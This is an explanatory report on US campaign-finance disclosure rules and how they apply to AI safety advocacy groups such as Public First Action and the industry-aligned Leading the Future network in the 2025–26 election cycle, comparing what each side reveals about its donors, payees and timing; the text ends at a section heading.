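# Should AI safety advocacy groups disclose less about their donors than their opponents do?

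## The question, and which donors US law makes public

Groups that campaign over US regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) can take several legal forms, and the form largely determines whether the public can find out who funds them. Donor disclosure means making public who gave money to a group, how much and when, whether by law or by choice. Disclosure became disputed in AI politics during the 2025–26 election cycle, when two camps raised tens of millions of dollars to influence the Congress that would write federal AI rules. AI safety advocacy groups campaign for rules meant to reduce serious harm from AI. Industry-aligned groups, which get most of their money from AI companies, their executives or their investors, want lighter regulation.

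The best-known safety group in this fight is Public First Action, and its main opponent is the political committee Leading the Future. AI companies have commercial interests on both sides. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, donated to Public First Action. Greg Brockman, the president of its competitor OpenAI, donated to Leading the Future, as did the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. Whatever Congress decides will bind both companies. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a study from Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter campaign finance law, classifies both as industry donors.

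Transformer, an online publication that covers AI and politics, published the criticism of Public First Action in April 2026, in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue and wants AI companies to tell the public more about their models. It is also a kind of nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, and it had sent at least $5.5 million to super PACs, which may spend without limit on elections. Anthropic, its only publicly known donor, had barred the use of its gift in federal elections, so the $5.5 million came from other donors, and voters could not learn who they were. Public First Action told Transformer that its general policy is not to comment on its donors. Leading the Future is itself a super PAC, so it had to list its contributors.

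The question for a board, a funder or a critic is whether an AI safety advocacy group that spends money to influence elections may tell the public less about the source of that money than the public can learn about its opponents' election money.

This question is about how a group should behave under current law. Whether Congress should permit the secrecy is a separate question, and a sensible person can favor disclosure on one and not the other. Someone who thinks the government shouldn't publish lists of political donors might still feel that a group asking companies for openness should publish its own. Another person might want Congress to outlaw anonymous election money but see little point in one small group disclosing first. Nothing in the public record suggests that Public First Action broke the law by giving to super PACs, which is common in Washington. Its board still has to decide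 whether to do so.

Whether one side discloses "less" depends partly on which money is compared. Leading the Future is open about its donors partly because of its legal form, and it also funds a nonprofit, Build American AI, whose donors the public cannot see. Every group of this sort also pays for polling, events and policy papers, and Transformer acknowledged that such work arguably has no vital need for funding transparency. The most important comparison is therefore between what each side discloses about its election money.

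### The organizations and the two agencies that watch them

Two federal agencies collect information about political donors. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) administers the Federal Election Campaign Act and publishes the reports it receives on its website. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) receives nonprofits' annual returns, which anyone may read, usually without the donors' names.

A **super PAC** is a committee that makes only independent expenditures. An independent expenditure is money spent on a message that expressly urges people to elect or defeat a named candidate, without coordinating with the candidate. Super PACs date from 2010, when the Supreme Court struck down the ban on election spending by corporations and unions in *Citizens United*, and a lower court then struck down the limits on gifts to committees that only spend independently. The rulings led to much more of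 this spending. Independent expenditures rose from $143.7 million in the 2008 cycle to nearly $1.4 billion in the 2016 cycle, according to figures in the D.C. Circuit's *Citizens for Responsibility & Ethics in Washington v. Federal Election Commission* (2020) (*CREW v. FEC*), the appeals court decision that matters most here.

A **501(c)(4)**, named for a section of the tax code, is a "social welfare" organization that is exempt from income tax and may lobby and do some election work. Donors cannot deduct their gifts to it from their taxes. A **501(c)(3)** is a charity. Its donors can deduct their gifts, but it may not support or oppose candidates. Most private foundations, such as those endowed by a single rich family, are also 501(c)(3)s but face tighter rules. A **donor-advised fund** is an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor pays in, takes the deduction immediately, and later recommends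 which charities the sponsor should send the money to.

"Dark money" is the usual name for election spending whose original source the public cannot see. The practice is mostly legal, though people often use the phrase as an accusation.

Now suppose a donor has $1 million, wants stricter rules on AI, and writes the check in March 2026. She has four ordinary routes.

| Route of the $1 million | What the public learns | What the FEC learns | What the IRS learns |
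|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to a super PAC | Her name, with the date and amount, usually within weeks | The same | Nothing from the committee |
| To a 501(c)(4) that buys candidate ads itself | The cost of the ads; her name only if her gift counts as an election "contribution" | The same | Her name only if it asks for the group's records |
| To a 501(c)(4) that gives to a super PAC | The nonprofit's name | The same | Her name only if it asks for the group's records |
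| Through a donor-advised fund to a 501(c)(3) | That the fund's sponsor made a grant to the charity, a year or more later | Nothing | Perhaps only her own claim for a deduction |

### Straight to a super PAC

A super PAC must list everyone who gives more than $200 in a calendar year, with the date and amount of each gift. For an individual such as our donor, it also reports a mailing address, an occupation and an employer.

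How soon a donor's name becomes public depends on the committee's filing schedule and whether it is an election year. In an election year, committees on a quarterly schedule report in mid-April, mid-July and mid-October, so a March gift is online by April 15. Committees on a monthly schedule report by the 20th of the following month. Disclosure is slower in off years: quarterly filers submitted only two reports covering 2025, so a gift made that January might not have been disclosed until the end of July.

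Donations made shortly before an election can also stay undisclosed until after the vote. For the election of November 3, 2026, super PACs had to file their last pre-election report by October 22, covering money received through October 14. The next report was due on December 3. Someone who gave $1 million on October 15 could therefore fund ads in October without being publicly named until December. Committees must report large independent expenditures within 24 or 48 hours, but those reports show what the committee bought and whom it supported or opposed, not who contributed.

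So even the most open route has a hole in it, and a group with nothing but a super PAC can use the hole.

### To a 501(c)(4) that buys its own ads

Which donors become public depends on tax law and campaign finance law, which do not fit together well. Tax law is the simpler of the two. Nonprofits list their larger donors on Schedule B of their annual return, Form 990. Until May 2020, 501(c)(4)s had to give the IRS these donors' names, though the IRS did not publish them. The Treasury then changed the rule. The Congressional Research Service's *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* (2025) reports that 501(c)(4)s may now leave the names off the return but must keep them in case the IRS asks. Supporters of the change thought the reports were burdensome and of little use in enforcing campaign finance law. Opponents said the IRS was losing one of the few records of where the groups' money originated.

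Under election law, a 501(c)(4) is not a political committee, and it doesn't have to file reports with the FEC until it pays for certain kinds of ads. Once it spends more than $250 in a year on independent expenditures, it must report them and identify some of its donors. *CREW v. FEC* was a dispute over which donors these groups must identify.

The case shows how little a donor had to do to stay hidden. Crossroads GPS, a Republican-leaning 501(c)(4), had made more than $100 million in independent expenditures without disclosing any contributions in its FEC reports. At a fundraiser in Tampa in 2012, the strategist Karl Rove told guests that a donor would give $3 million to help elect Josh Mandel, the Republican Senate candidate in Ohio, and wanted others to match it. The guests gave $1.3 million. Crossroads then played fourteen television ads aimed at Democratic Senate candidates and asked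 for more money. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, complained to the FEC that Crossroads should have named these donors.

The FEC's lawyers recommended dismissing the complaint, and the agency's own rule gave them some support. Since 1980 the FEC had required a nonprofit to name only donors who gave to further "the reported independent expenditure", meaning a particular ad buy. Under that rule, Crossroads did not have to name a donor who wanted to help Mandel win but left the choice of ads to the group. The commissioners split three to three and closed the case.

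CREW sued, and a district judge threw the rule out in 2018. The D.C. Circuit agreed in August 2020, relying on the text of the statute, which contains two duties. One provision requires a group that makes independent expenditures to report the name, date and amount for "all contributions received" above $200. Another requires it to identify people who gave more than $200 to further "an independent expenditure". The FEC's rule had changed "an" to "the reported" and ignored the broader provision. According to the FEC's summary, *Appeals court affirms invalidation of disclosure rule in Crossroads GPS v. CREW* (2020), everyone who falls under the narrower provision must also appear under the broader one, and the narrower one adds whether the donor meant the money for independent expenditures or for the group's other election work.

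A 501(c)(4) does not necessarily have to name everyone who gives it more than $200, because the statute covers only "contributions", meaning gifts made to influence a federal election. Earlier Supreme Court cases, which the appeals court relied on, describe the term as money earmarked for political purposes, or funds intended to influence elections. The judges said they did not need to define its exact boundary, and they did not decide the constitutional question. The group's next quarterly report should name a donor who writes "for your election work" on the check, but the group could argue for leaving out a donor who writes "general support".

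Some groups have made that argument. Campaign Legal Center's *Court Decision Upholds Transparency* describes one example, House Majority Forward, a Democratic-aligned nonprofit. In August 2019, after the district court's ruling had taken effect, the group reported $1.1 million in ads for a candidate in a North Carolina special election and named no contributors. The Center campaigns for disclosure and picked its examples accordingly, but the filing is a matter of public record. In 2022 the FEC issued an interim rule, effective that September 30, that deleted the invalid language without adding a replacement that would have settled the point, so the statute alone now governs. When the Crossroads case came back to the commissioners, they deadlocked again and dismissed it a second time. The agency's lawyers had advised that punishing a group for following the old rule would be unfair.

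Whether our donor's name becomes public also depends on the kind of ad. If the nonprofit buys a television spot that mentions a candidate shortly before an election but doesn't tell anyone how to vote, the ad is legally an electioneering communication. Another appeals court ruling, from 2016, left a looser disclosure rule in place for these ads, and the Congressional Research Service says that groups may still omit donors from the reports in some cases. Outside the pre-election windows (30 days before a primary, 60 before a general election), such an ad needs no FEC report. Public First Action ran one saying that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking viewers to call him about AI safeguards. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* noted that the IRS would not necessarily treat that as political activity either.

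The same article describes the only real limit on this route, which is that election work may not be a 501(c)(4)'s "primary" activity. Lawyers usually take this to mean that it must stay under half of spending. The IRS has never written down half as a safe number, so cautious groups stay well below it. In recent years, Congress has forbidden the Treasury to spend money on new rules for 501(c)(4) status.

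The ceiling applies to the group's total spending, so a gift made on condition that none of it goes to elections can still let the group spend more of other donors' money on them. If our donor's $1 million is all the nonprofit has, it can put somewhat less than $500,000 into elections. If a second donor then gives $1 million with that condition, the total is $2 million, and nearly all of the first donor's money can go to candidate ads. Anthropic's gift carried that kind of condition. Only Public First Action's full accounts would show how much of the extra room, if any, it used.

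Election law sets a second limit. If influencing federal elections becomes a group's major purpose, the FEC can treat it as a political committee, which must list its contributors. In practice, enforcement has depended on whether commissioners were willing to act.

### To a 501(c)(4) that gives to a super PAC

This is the route that Transformer criticized, usually known as a pass-through. The nonprofit gives to a super PAC, which reports the gift under the nonprofit's name, so the public doesn't see who funded the nonprofit. In *CREW v. FEC*, the D.C. Circuit called such groups "a kind of pass-through, non-disclosure vehicle", but its ruling didn't change the arrangement. The duty to name donors falls on nonprofits that make independent expenditures, and the statute treats a gift to a super PAC as a contribution instead. A nonprofit that buys its own candidate ads must now at least work out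 which of its donors count as contributors, while one that gives the same money to a super PAC and buys no such ads itself does not. If anything, the ruling made the pass-through comparatively more attractive to donors who want privacy.

Money for a super PAC counts as election work, so the tax ceiling still applies. The nonprofit's annual return will list its payments to political organizations, but the public still won't see who our donor is. For a group on a calendar year, the return is due in May, or in November with the usual extension, so the public might not see the 2026 figures until a year after the election.

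A donor cannot legally hide a campaign contribution by having a nonprofit make it for her. The federal ban on straw donors forbids anyone to make a contribution in another's name, to let their name be used for one, or to knowingly accept one. A knowing and willful violation that involves $25,000 or more in a year can bring up to five years in prison. The familiar case is an employer who reimburses staff for their campaign donations, but the ban covers organizations too. In 2012 the American Conservative Union, a nonprofit, received $1.8 million and almost immediately sent $1.71 million to a super PAC called Now or Never, which reported the Union as the donor. In 2017 the FEC settled the case for a $350,000 penalty.

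Whether a pass-through is lawful or a crime depends mostly on who controls the money. If our donor gives to the nonprofit because she likes its work, and its board later decides to fund a super PAC, the contribution belongs to the nonprofit. If she tells the director that the million is for the super PAC and the director forwards it, the contribution is hers and the report is false. Many cases are less clear, such as a hint over dinner, a check that arrives the day before the transfer, or a group with one large donor and no other business. So a donor who wants lawful privacy has to give up her say over the money, at least for election use, and a careful board will want minutes showing that it made the decision itself.

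The arrangement also shifts some of the work of checking donors from the public to the group. Federal law bars foreign nationals from spending on American elections and bars federal contractors from contributing. Reporters and opponents can check the donors a super PAC names against those bans, but if it lists only a nonprofit, they have to trust that the group has checked.

### Through a donor-advised fund to a charity

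Much AI safety work, such as research and public education, takes place inside charities, and charities in general receive a lot of money through this last route. Money given this way cannot buy election ads. The comparison includes it because critics of "hidden funding" often don't distinguish it from money that can, and because this route hides a donor better than any of the others.

Our donor pays $1 million into her account at a sponsoring charity and later recommends a grant to an AI policy nonprofit. The sponsor's public return lists the grant but not whose account it came from. The nonprofit reports the sponsor as its donor, but only to the IRS. She can also ask the sponsor not to give the nonprofit her name.

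Charities, unlike 501(c)(4)s, must still report large donors to the IRS confidentially, but a charity with broad public support lists only donors who gave more than 2 percent of the year's contributions or $5,000, whichever is greater. At a national sponsor that takes in $10 billion a year, the threshold is $200 million, far more than her gift. The government may have no record of the gift beyond the deduction she claims on her own tax return, which shows only that she gave to the sponsor.

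If the same donor had instead put the $1 million into her own private foundation, anyone could read the foundation's tax return, Form 990-PF, which names its large contributors and lists every grant with its recipient and purpose. Foundations may not earmark grants for campaigning, so this route is also closed to election money. Two donors can therefore give the same sum to the same charity, with the same tax benefit, and one can be publicly identified while the other stays completely hidden, because of the type of account each opened.

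### Arizona's way of finding the original source

Federal law requires a political committee to disclose its donors, and Arizona also requires disclosure of who gave to those donors. In November 2022, about 72 percent of the state's voters approved Proposition 211, the Voters' Right to Know Act, which tries to trace election money to its original source, the person or business whose own income or wealth it first came from. Opponents have challenged the law in state and federal court.

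The act applies to a "covered person", meaning anyone who spends more than $50,000 in an election cycle on media in statewide campaigns, or more than $25,000 in other campaigns. Media spending covers ads that urge a vote, ads that attack or promote a candidate in the six months before an election, and research or polling that goes into them. Some spenders are exempt, including individuals who use only their own money.

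A covered person must file a first report within five days of reaching the threshold and further reports as its spending grows. The reports name every original source of more than $5,000 and every intermediary that passed on more than that amount. So that the covered person can trace its funding, a nonprofit that has given it more than $5,000 must identify, within ten days of a request, everyone who supplied more than $2,500 of that money. If the money came through another organization, the nonprofit must trace it back through that one too. The ads must name the three largest original sources.

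Before a group spends or transfers a donor's money for campaign media, it must warn the donor and allow 21 days to opt out. If our donor opts out, the group can keep her $1 million without disclosing her name, but it must pay for the ads with someone else's money. A source is also exempt from disclosure if they can show a reasonable probability that being named would put them or their family at serious risk of physical harm. Violators face a penalty of one to three times the amount they failed to report properly.

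Under these rules, a committee that received the $1 million from a nonprofit and spent it on the governor's race would have to report the original donor as well as the nonprofit. But the act applies only to Arizona's own elections, because federal law overrides state rules on races for Congress. An AI group backing U.S. House and Senate candidates in Arizona would not have to report anything to the state under it. Proposition 211 would be useful to such a group mainly as an example, with tested forms and definitions, of what it would take to publish the original sources of its money voluntarily.

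### Whether anyone is enforcing the federal rules

For nearly all of the 2025–26 cycle, the FEC could not open an investigation, approve an enforcement action or issue a rule, because each requires four commissioners and the six-seat agency had fewer. In an April 2026 court filing, the FEC (2026) said it had lacked a quorum since May 1, 2025, and could not even authorize its lawyers to defend the suit. Two commissioners remained, both Democrats. Greenwood (2026) reported in *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees* that the backlog of enforcement cases had doubled in a year, from 154 to 307, and that the electronic filing system had outages days before the midterms, after a suspected hack.

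The FEC may soon regain its quorum. The Senate was due to vote on December 7, 2026 on more than 100 nominees, including two Republicans for the FEC, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, and confirmation looked likely, according to *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). Woodson is very probably the Andrew G. Woodson listed in the *CREW v. FEC* opinion as a lawyer for Crossroads GPS. The commission would then have exactly four members, two from each party, and every enforcement decision would need all four votes. The commission had six members when it heard the Crossroads case and still did not reach four votes.

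Without a quorum, FEC staff kept processing and publishing reports and flagging missing data and excessive contributions, so the public could still look up a super PAC's donors throughout the campaign. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Justice Department can prosecute crimes such as straw donations even when the FEC lacks a quorum. In April 2025 President Trump directed the Attorney General to investigate alleged straw and foreign donations through online fundraising platforms, though that is a different matter from a nonprofit's gift to a super PAC. People who file complaints with the FEC can also sue it for failing to act, and in some circumstances can then sue the alleged violator themselves.

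The work that stopped was the part a 501(c)(4) would most need. No one could get an advisory opinion on whether a "general support" donor counts as a contributor, and no one faced a penalty for guessing wrong. But the law stayed in force throughout, and the government has five years to seek civil penalties, so a group that wrongly left a donor out of a 2026 report could still be penalized for it in 2031.

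## Comparing what the two sides disclose

Whether AI safety groups disclose less than their opponents depends on the information in question. Public First Action discloses much less than Leading the Future about the source of its election money. The two sides are closer on what donors allowed their money to pay for, who got paid, and how long it took for this information to come out, and the formal complaint about payments is against Leading the Future's side.

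In both the Leading the Future and Public First Action networks, a central organization gives to one super PAC that backs Democrats and another that backs Republicans. Leading the Future's central organization has to name its donors, but Public First Action's does not.

### Who funds Public First Action's super PACs

Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded the nonprofit Public First Action. On the eve of the election, Koltai (2026), writing for the investigative outlet Bellingcat in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined the FEC filings of three groups that the nonprofit funds. It had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans, and $1 million to Public First, which is bipartisan. The total, $24.3 million, is more than four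 times the sum that Transformer criticized in April.

Anthropic is still the only publicly known donor to the nonprofit Public First Action. It has given $40 million in two gifts and says that neither can be used to influence the election of any candidate. If the group kept to that condition, all of the $24.3 million came from other donors, whom it has not named.

The group seems to have had enough money from other donors to do this. In June it announced that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, so other donors had given more than $60 million. The transfers to super PACs come to about 40 percent of that amount. Public First Action may therefore have been able to stay under the tax ceiling on election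 work without Anthropic's money, provided it spends the rest of the other donors' money on other things.

These totals are the group's own claims, and it has been vague about what they cover. When Carson told the *New York Times* early in the year that the group had raised nearly $50 million, Transformer asked whether that figure covered the nonprofit alone or the super PACs as well. The group's spokesperson didn't answer.

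The unnamed donors could be a handful of rich people or several hundred employees of AI companies. In a July news article republished by Rep. Lieu's office, Carson said the donors included staff of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X. Raising $20 million in ten days suggests that at least a few of the gifts were very large, but nobody outside the group can check.

The super PACs also take gifts directly, and those donors are public. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page on a website that tracks political money, lists about $4.3 million from individuals up to June 2026. Nearly three quarters of it came from people at Anthropic. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave $1 million. Among the technical staff, Peter Lofgren gave $999,900, Shauna Kravec $500,000, Jan Leike $400,000 and Nicholas Joseph $250,000. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave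 $500,000, and an employee of Google DeepMind gave $250,000. Cohen told Transformer that using a nonprofit to keep some donors private "seems pretty standard."

Together, the named individuals gave roughly one-seventh of what the three super PACs received, unless large named gifts arrived after June. The unnamed share may be higher than that implies, because the network gave another $3 million in October to a super PAC backing Scott Wiener, a California candidate for Congress, as Hashim and Irwin reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026). If the nonprofit gave that money, its transfers total more than $24.3 million.

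Citation Needed describes Anthropic as the chief funder of these super PACs, which is wrong if the company's condition held. In that case, the company's own money went elsewhere and most of the election money came from people nobody can identify, though Anthropic's staff are the largest group among the named donors. The mistake is easy to make when a nonprofit has only one known donor.

### Who funds Leading the Future

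Koltai and Campaign Legal Center (2026) both give the usual figure for Leading the Future, $125 million from named donors. Campaign Legal Center's complaint to the FEC lists the gifts: $50 million from the firm Andreessen Horowitz, $25 million each from its founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $12.5 million each from Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, and $100,000 from Perplexity, an AI search company.

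The committee's balances don't fit a total of $125 million. It held roughly $51 million at the end of March (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*) and $31.5 million at the end of June (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*), and it took in nothing in the third quarter. Koltai counts about $52 million paid out since the committee began. Had it received $125 million, it would have had some $73 million left in the fall, but Hashim and Irwin found just over $20 million in the accounts of the entire network. A later count by the Intercept found $34 million, still less than half of the expected $73 million.

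Receipts of about $75 million would fit, made up of $50 million that the network had disclosed before April and $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders in the first quarter of 2026. The gap is most likely due to double counting. FEC rules attribute a contribution from a firm taxed as a partnership to both the firm and its partners, and a search of the database returns both entries. So the firm's $50 million and the founders' two $25 million gifts are probably the same money.

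On that reading, two thirds of Leading the Future's money came from one venture capital firm and its founders, and nearly all the rest came from the Brockmans. Lonsdale Enterprises, which appears to belong to Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, gave $250,000 to Leading the Future's Republican affiliate, American Mission, and the investor Ron Conway gave $500,000 to its Democratic affiliate, Think Big. So the sources of nearly all the super PACs' money are public, whichever total is right.

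In April, however, the network announced that it and its affiliated groups had raised more than $140 million, about $64 million of which does not appear in any federal report. Part of that $64 million may be pledges that donors had not yet paid, including a planned second gift from Brockman that never arrived. Part may be held by Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4).

Build American AI started in October 2025. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described its job as running issue ads to promote the industry's program in Congress and the states. Transformer wrote that it "almost certainly" has donors besides Leading the Future. Campaign Legal Center's complaint cites *Wired*'s reporting that the group pays lifestyle influencers to promote American AI.

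Each network has a nonprofit with undisclosed donors, and the undisclosed amount could be tens of millions of dollars in each case. But Public First Action's nonprofit funds super PACs, and when Transformer checked in April, it was the only AI-related 501(c)(4) that did. By contrast, the donors to the super PACs in Leading the Future's network are the people and firms named above.

### What the money was for

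A gift to a super PAC is for elections, but a gift to a 501(c)(4) might pay for a policy paper or an attack ad. The conditions a donor attaches therefore matter, and the public seldom sees them.

When Anthropic (2026) first announced its $20 million gift, on February 12, 2026, it wrote that the money would support public education about AI and promote safeguards, and that "vast resources have flowed to political organizations that oppose these efforts." It did not mention any limit on using the money for elections. Bloomberg, the *Washington Post* and Transformer all took the gift to be money for the midterms.

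Anthropic disclosed its restriction only after Transformer asked, two months later, whether the donation complied with the ban on political contributions by federal contractors. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected the earlier coverage. Transformer argued that the confusion probably helped the group, because candidates and other donors believed that a very rich company was funding its campaign spending. That is plausible, though no public evidence shows that either organization intended it.

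On July 21 Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million gift and stated in the first paragraph that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate "for federal, state, or local ..." In April it had mentioned only federal elections. The first gift may always have carried the wider condition, or the company may have tightened the terms later. The gift agreements are not public, so outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the terms and no accounts showing whether Public First Action followed them.

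Public First Action has published less than Anthropic. It has not said publicly what portion of its money it can spend on elections, though Transformer asked it directly. Voters can find out what the group gave to super PACs but not what its donors thought they were paying for.

On the other side, the uncertainty is about whose interests a gift represents. OpenAI says the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity and that the company is staying out of the midterms. The gift is publicly listed with Greg Brockman's employer, so anyone can judge how much the distinction between personal and company giving matters.

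The same goes for Amodei's $1 million and the roughly $2.2 million from other Anthropic staff. Both companies say they keep corporate money out of candidate elections, while their leaders give large sums of their own to opposing sides. Anthropic also has a conventional political committee, AnthroPAC, which can give directly to candidates. Employees fund it, and the law caps each employee's contributions at $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

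Perplexity's $100,000 gift raises the contractor question again. Transformer described the company as a government contractor and reported that the gift came from a technically separate entity called Perplex AI. The FEC has in the past tolerated gifts from one company in a corporate family when a different one held the contracts, so this may well be lawful. If the arrangement was meant to hide the donor, it did so poorly, since Campaign Legal Center listed the donor as Perplexity. Readers would have no comparable information about a gift passed through another entity to Public First Action.

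### Who was paid

Super PACs must report whom they pay as well as who pays them. They have to list every recipient of more than $200 in a year, with the date, amount and purpose. Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint on May 5, 2026, accusing American Mission and Think Big of evading this rule.

By April, Think Big had paid $6.5 million, about 97 percent of its spending, to Lantern Production Consultants LLC. American Mission had paid $4.1 million, or 94 percent, to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. Both companies registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025, and gave the address of a mail center in Nevada. Neither had a website, and Campaign Legal Center could find no clients for either one outside the network. The reported services included polling, television ads, text messages, website work and banking fees, a wide range for one new firm.

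The sums have since grown. By late October, American Mission had reported $17.4 million through Summit Ridge and Think Big had reported $21.3 million through Lantern, according to an Intercept analysis summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The total of $38.7 million is nearly all of the $40 million that Leading the Future had given the two committees.

Using a middleman is not in itself a violation. Under a 1983 FEC opinion on Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, a committee need not list the subcontractors its media firm hires. The commission relied on the facts that the firm was separate from the campaign, had negotiated its contract at arm's length, and expected to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center argues that none of this is true of Lantern and Summit Ridge, so the super PACs should have reported the businesses that did the work.

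The complaint cites cases in which the FEC took that view. Louis "Woody" Jenkins, a Senate candidate in 1996, admitted paying a phone-bank company through his media firm so that its name would stay off his reports. The phone-bank company had ties to the white supremacist David Duke. In 2017 the FEC settled with Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign, which had used a vendor to pass payments to an Iowa state senator.

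Campaign Legal Center also acknowledges a weaker precedent in a footnote. In 2022 three commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint, reasoning that a committee must disclose its vendor's payments to subcontractors only when the vendor is a mere conduit. If Lantern and Summit Ridge actually plan the campaigns and manage the subcontractors, they might not count as conduits.

The evidence against the super PACs is circumstantial. Campaign Legal Center has not identified the companies' owners or any hidden vendor. The super PACs deny wrongdoing and say they complied with the law (Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*). The FEC had no quorum to act on the complaint, so it did not rule before voters went to the polls.

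A Campaign Legal Center lawyer suggested to the Intercept that the real vendors may not want anyone to know they work for an AI super PAC. That would be understandable, and it is close to the reason donors prefer a nonprofit. But vendors' names are useful to the public because a super PAC is not allowed to coordinate with the candidates it helps, and a shared consultant is one way they might do so.

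Leading the Future's consultants may be just as hard to identify. Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, says the committee pays them through another company, Prusik Partners LLC.

The complaint does not concern Public First Action's super PACs, which have the same duty to list payees. Public First Action itself is a nonprofit and does not have that duty. Its annual return, like Build American AI's, will give totals by category and name only the five highest-paid contractors. So a voter can learn less than the law intends about who Leading the Future's super PACs paid, and very little about what either nonprofit bought.

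### How long the public waited

Direct gifts on both sides became public on the FEC's schedule, which is slower than a campaign's. Amodei gave $1 million to Public First on May 4. The gift became public in filings released on July 15, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). By then, New York's June primary, on which the network had spent most heavily, was over. In the same quarter as the gift, Public First gave $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy, the committee that ran the campaign there.

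Leading the Future disclosed its donors after a similar delay. The committee registered in August 2025, and American Mission began buying election ads in December. No FEC report named the committee's contributors until the end of January 2026, although the press had identified the main ones much earlier.

Disclosure also lags just before an election. In October, Leading the Future's newest super PAC, Building the Future, which supports data centers, spent $400,000 supporting Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina. Its third-quarter report showed no donations, so Hashim and Irwin concluded that the money must have arrived after September 30. Donors who gave late enough could stay private until December. The network's biggest bet of the general election failed, as Stan reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

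Safety groups could use the same gap. Tomorrow Together, a new pro-safety super PAC, announced $4 million in spending in the same month.

These delays last weeks or months and affect both networks. The public may never learn the names of most donors to Public First Action's nonprofit. Anthropic is the exception because it announced each of its gifts.

### Other groups in the same field

Comparing only two networks leaves out a good deal of AI money. Curi reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026) that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on federal races by mid-October. Public First Action's $24.3 million is about half of that. Much of the rest came from researchers and investors who gave under their own names. One of them, Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that Leading the Future's early fundraising prompted the gifts.

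Guardrails Alliance, the second large group on the safety side, started in June with $5 million from tech employees, labor unions and parents, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech's $100M war chest* (2026). By October it had raised $11.7 million across a super PAC and a 501(c)(4), but the total is not broken down between them. The super PAC spent $1.2 million against three candidates whom Leading the Future had backed, as Curi reported in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (2026). If the nonprofit pays for the super PAC's ads, Guardrails Alliance is open to the same criticism as Public First Action.

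Innovation Council Action is a 501(c)(4) that promotes President Trump's AI policies. Taylor Budowich, formerly Trump's deputy chief of staff, leads it and said it planned to spend $100 million. It does not name its donors, whose money has so far funded videos and social media posts. Transformer looked for signs of election work and reported in *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* that it found no federal campaign ads or gifts to federal committees.

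In 2025, Meta set up and sponsored committees to influence state politics, including the American Technology Excellence Project and a committee for California. Meta's backing is public, but the committees' spending is harder to trace because states collect their own reports and readers have to search each state's separately.

Many safety organizations do no election work, and their largest funders are fairly easy to find. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy formerly called Open Philanthropy, has funded AI safety work for years and publishes a database of its grants. Critics use such links in their attacks. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, criticized organizations that warn about AI for having the backing of Anthropic's allies, and Curi also notes that Coefficient Giving has close ties to Anthropic executives.

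Practice among the charities varies:

- METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, names its major philanthropic funders and says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations.
- The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has identified Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, as the source of its largest gift.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, announced in 2021 that an anonymous donor had given $15.6 million in cryptocurrency. It published the amount and the schedule on which it could spend the money.

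The last case shows that a group can tell the public how much it received and on what terms without naming the donor, a distinction that Public First Action's critics and defenders tend to overlook. Public First Action has not made such a disclosure for the $24.3 million.

### Where the charge holds

| What a voter might ask | Public First Action's network | Leading the Future's network | Does the safety side disclose less? |
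|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave the super PACs their money? | $24.3 million under the nonprofit's name; about $4.3 million from named people | About $75 million on the likeliest count, nearly all from one firm, its founders and the Brockmans | Yes, by a wide margin |
| Who funds the nonprofit? | Anthropic, $40 million; the rest unnamed | Leading the Future; any others unnamed | No; slightly more is public, thanks to Anthropic |
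| What could the money pay for? | Anthropic's condition, public after two months; other terms unknown | Elections, for the super PACs; the nonprofit's terms unknown | Unknown for the nonprofits; yes for election money |
| Who got paid? | Super PACs must list payees; the nonprofit's are mostly hidden | $38.7 million through two companies with no other known clients; the nonprofit's are mostly hidden | No sign of it; the formal complaint is against the other side |
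| How soon could anyone know? | Weeks or months for direct gifts; never for most of the nonprofit's donors | Weeks or months for gifts to super PACs; never for the nonprofit's donors | Yes for election money; otherwise the same |

The post-election reports due on December 3 can add late donors and raise the totals on either side, but they can't identify the donors behind the $24.3 million.

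## Judging the risk to named donors

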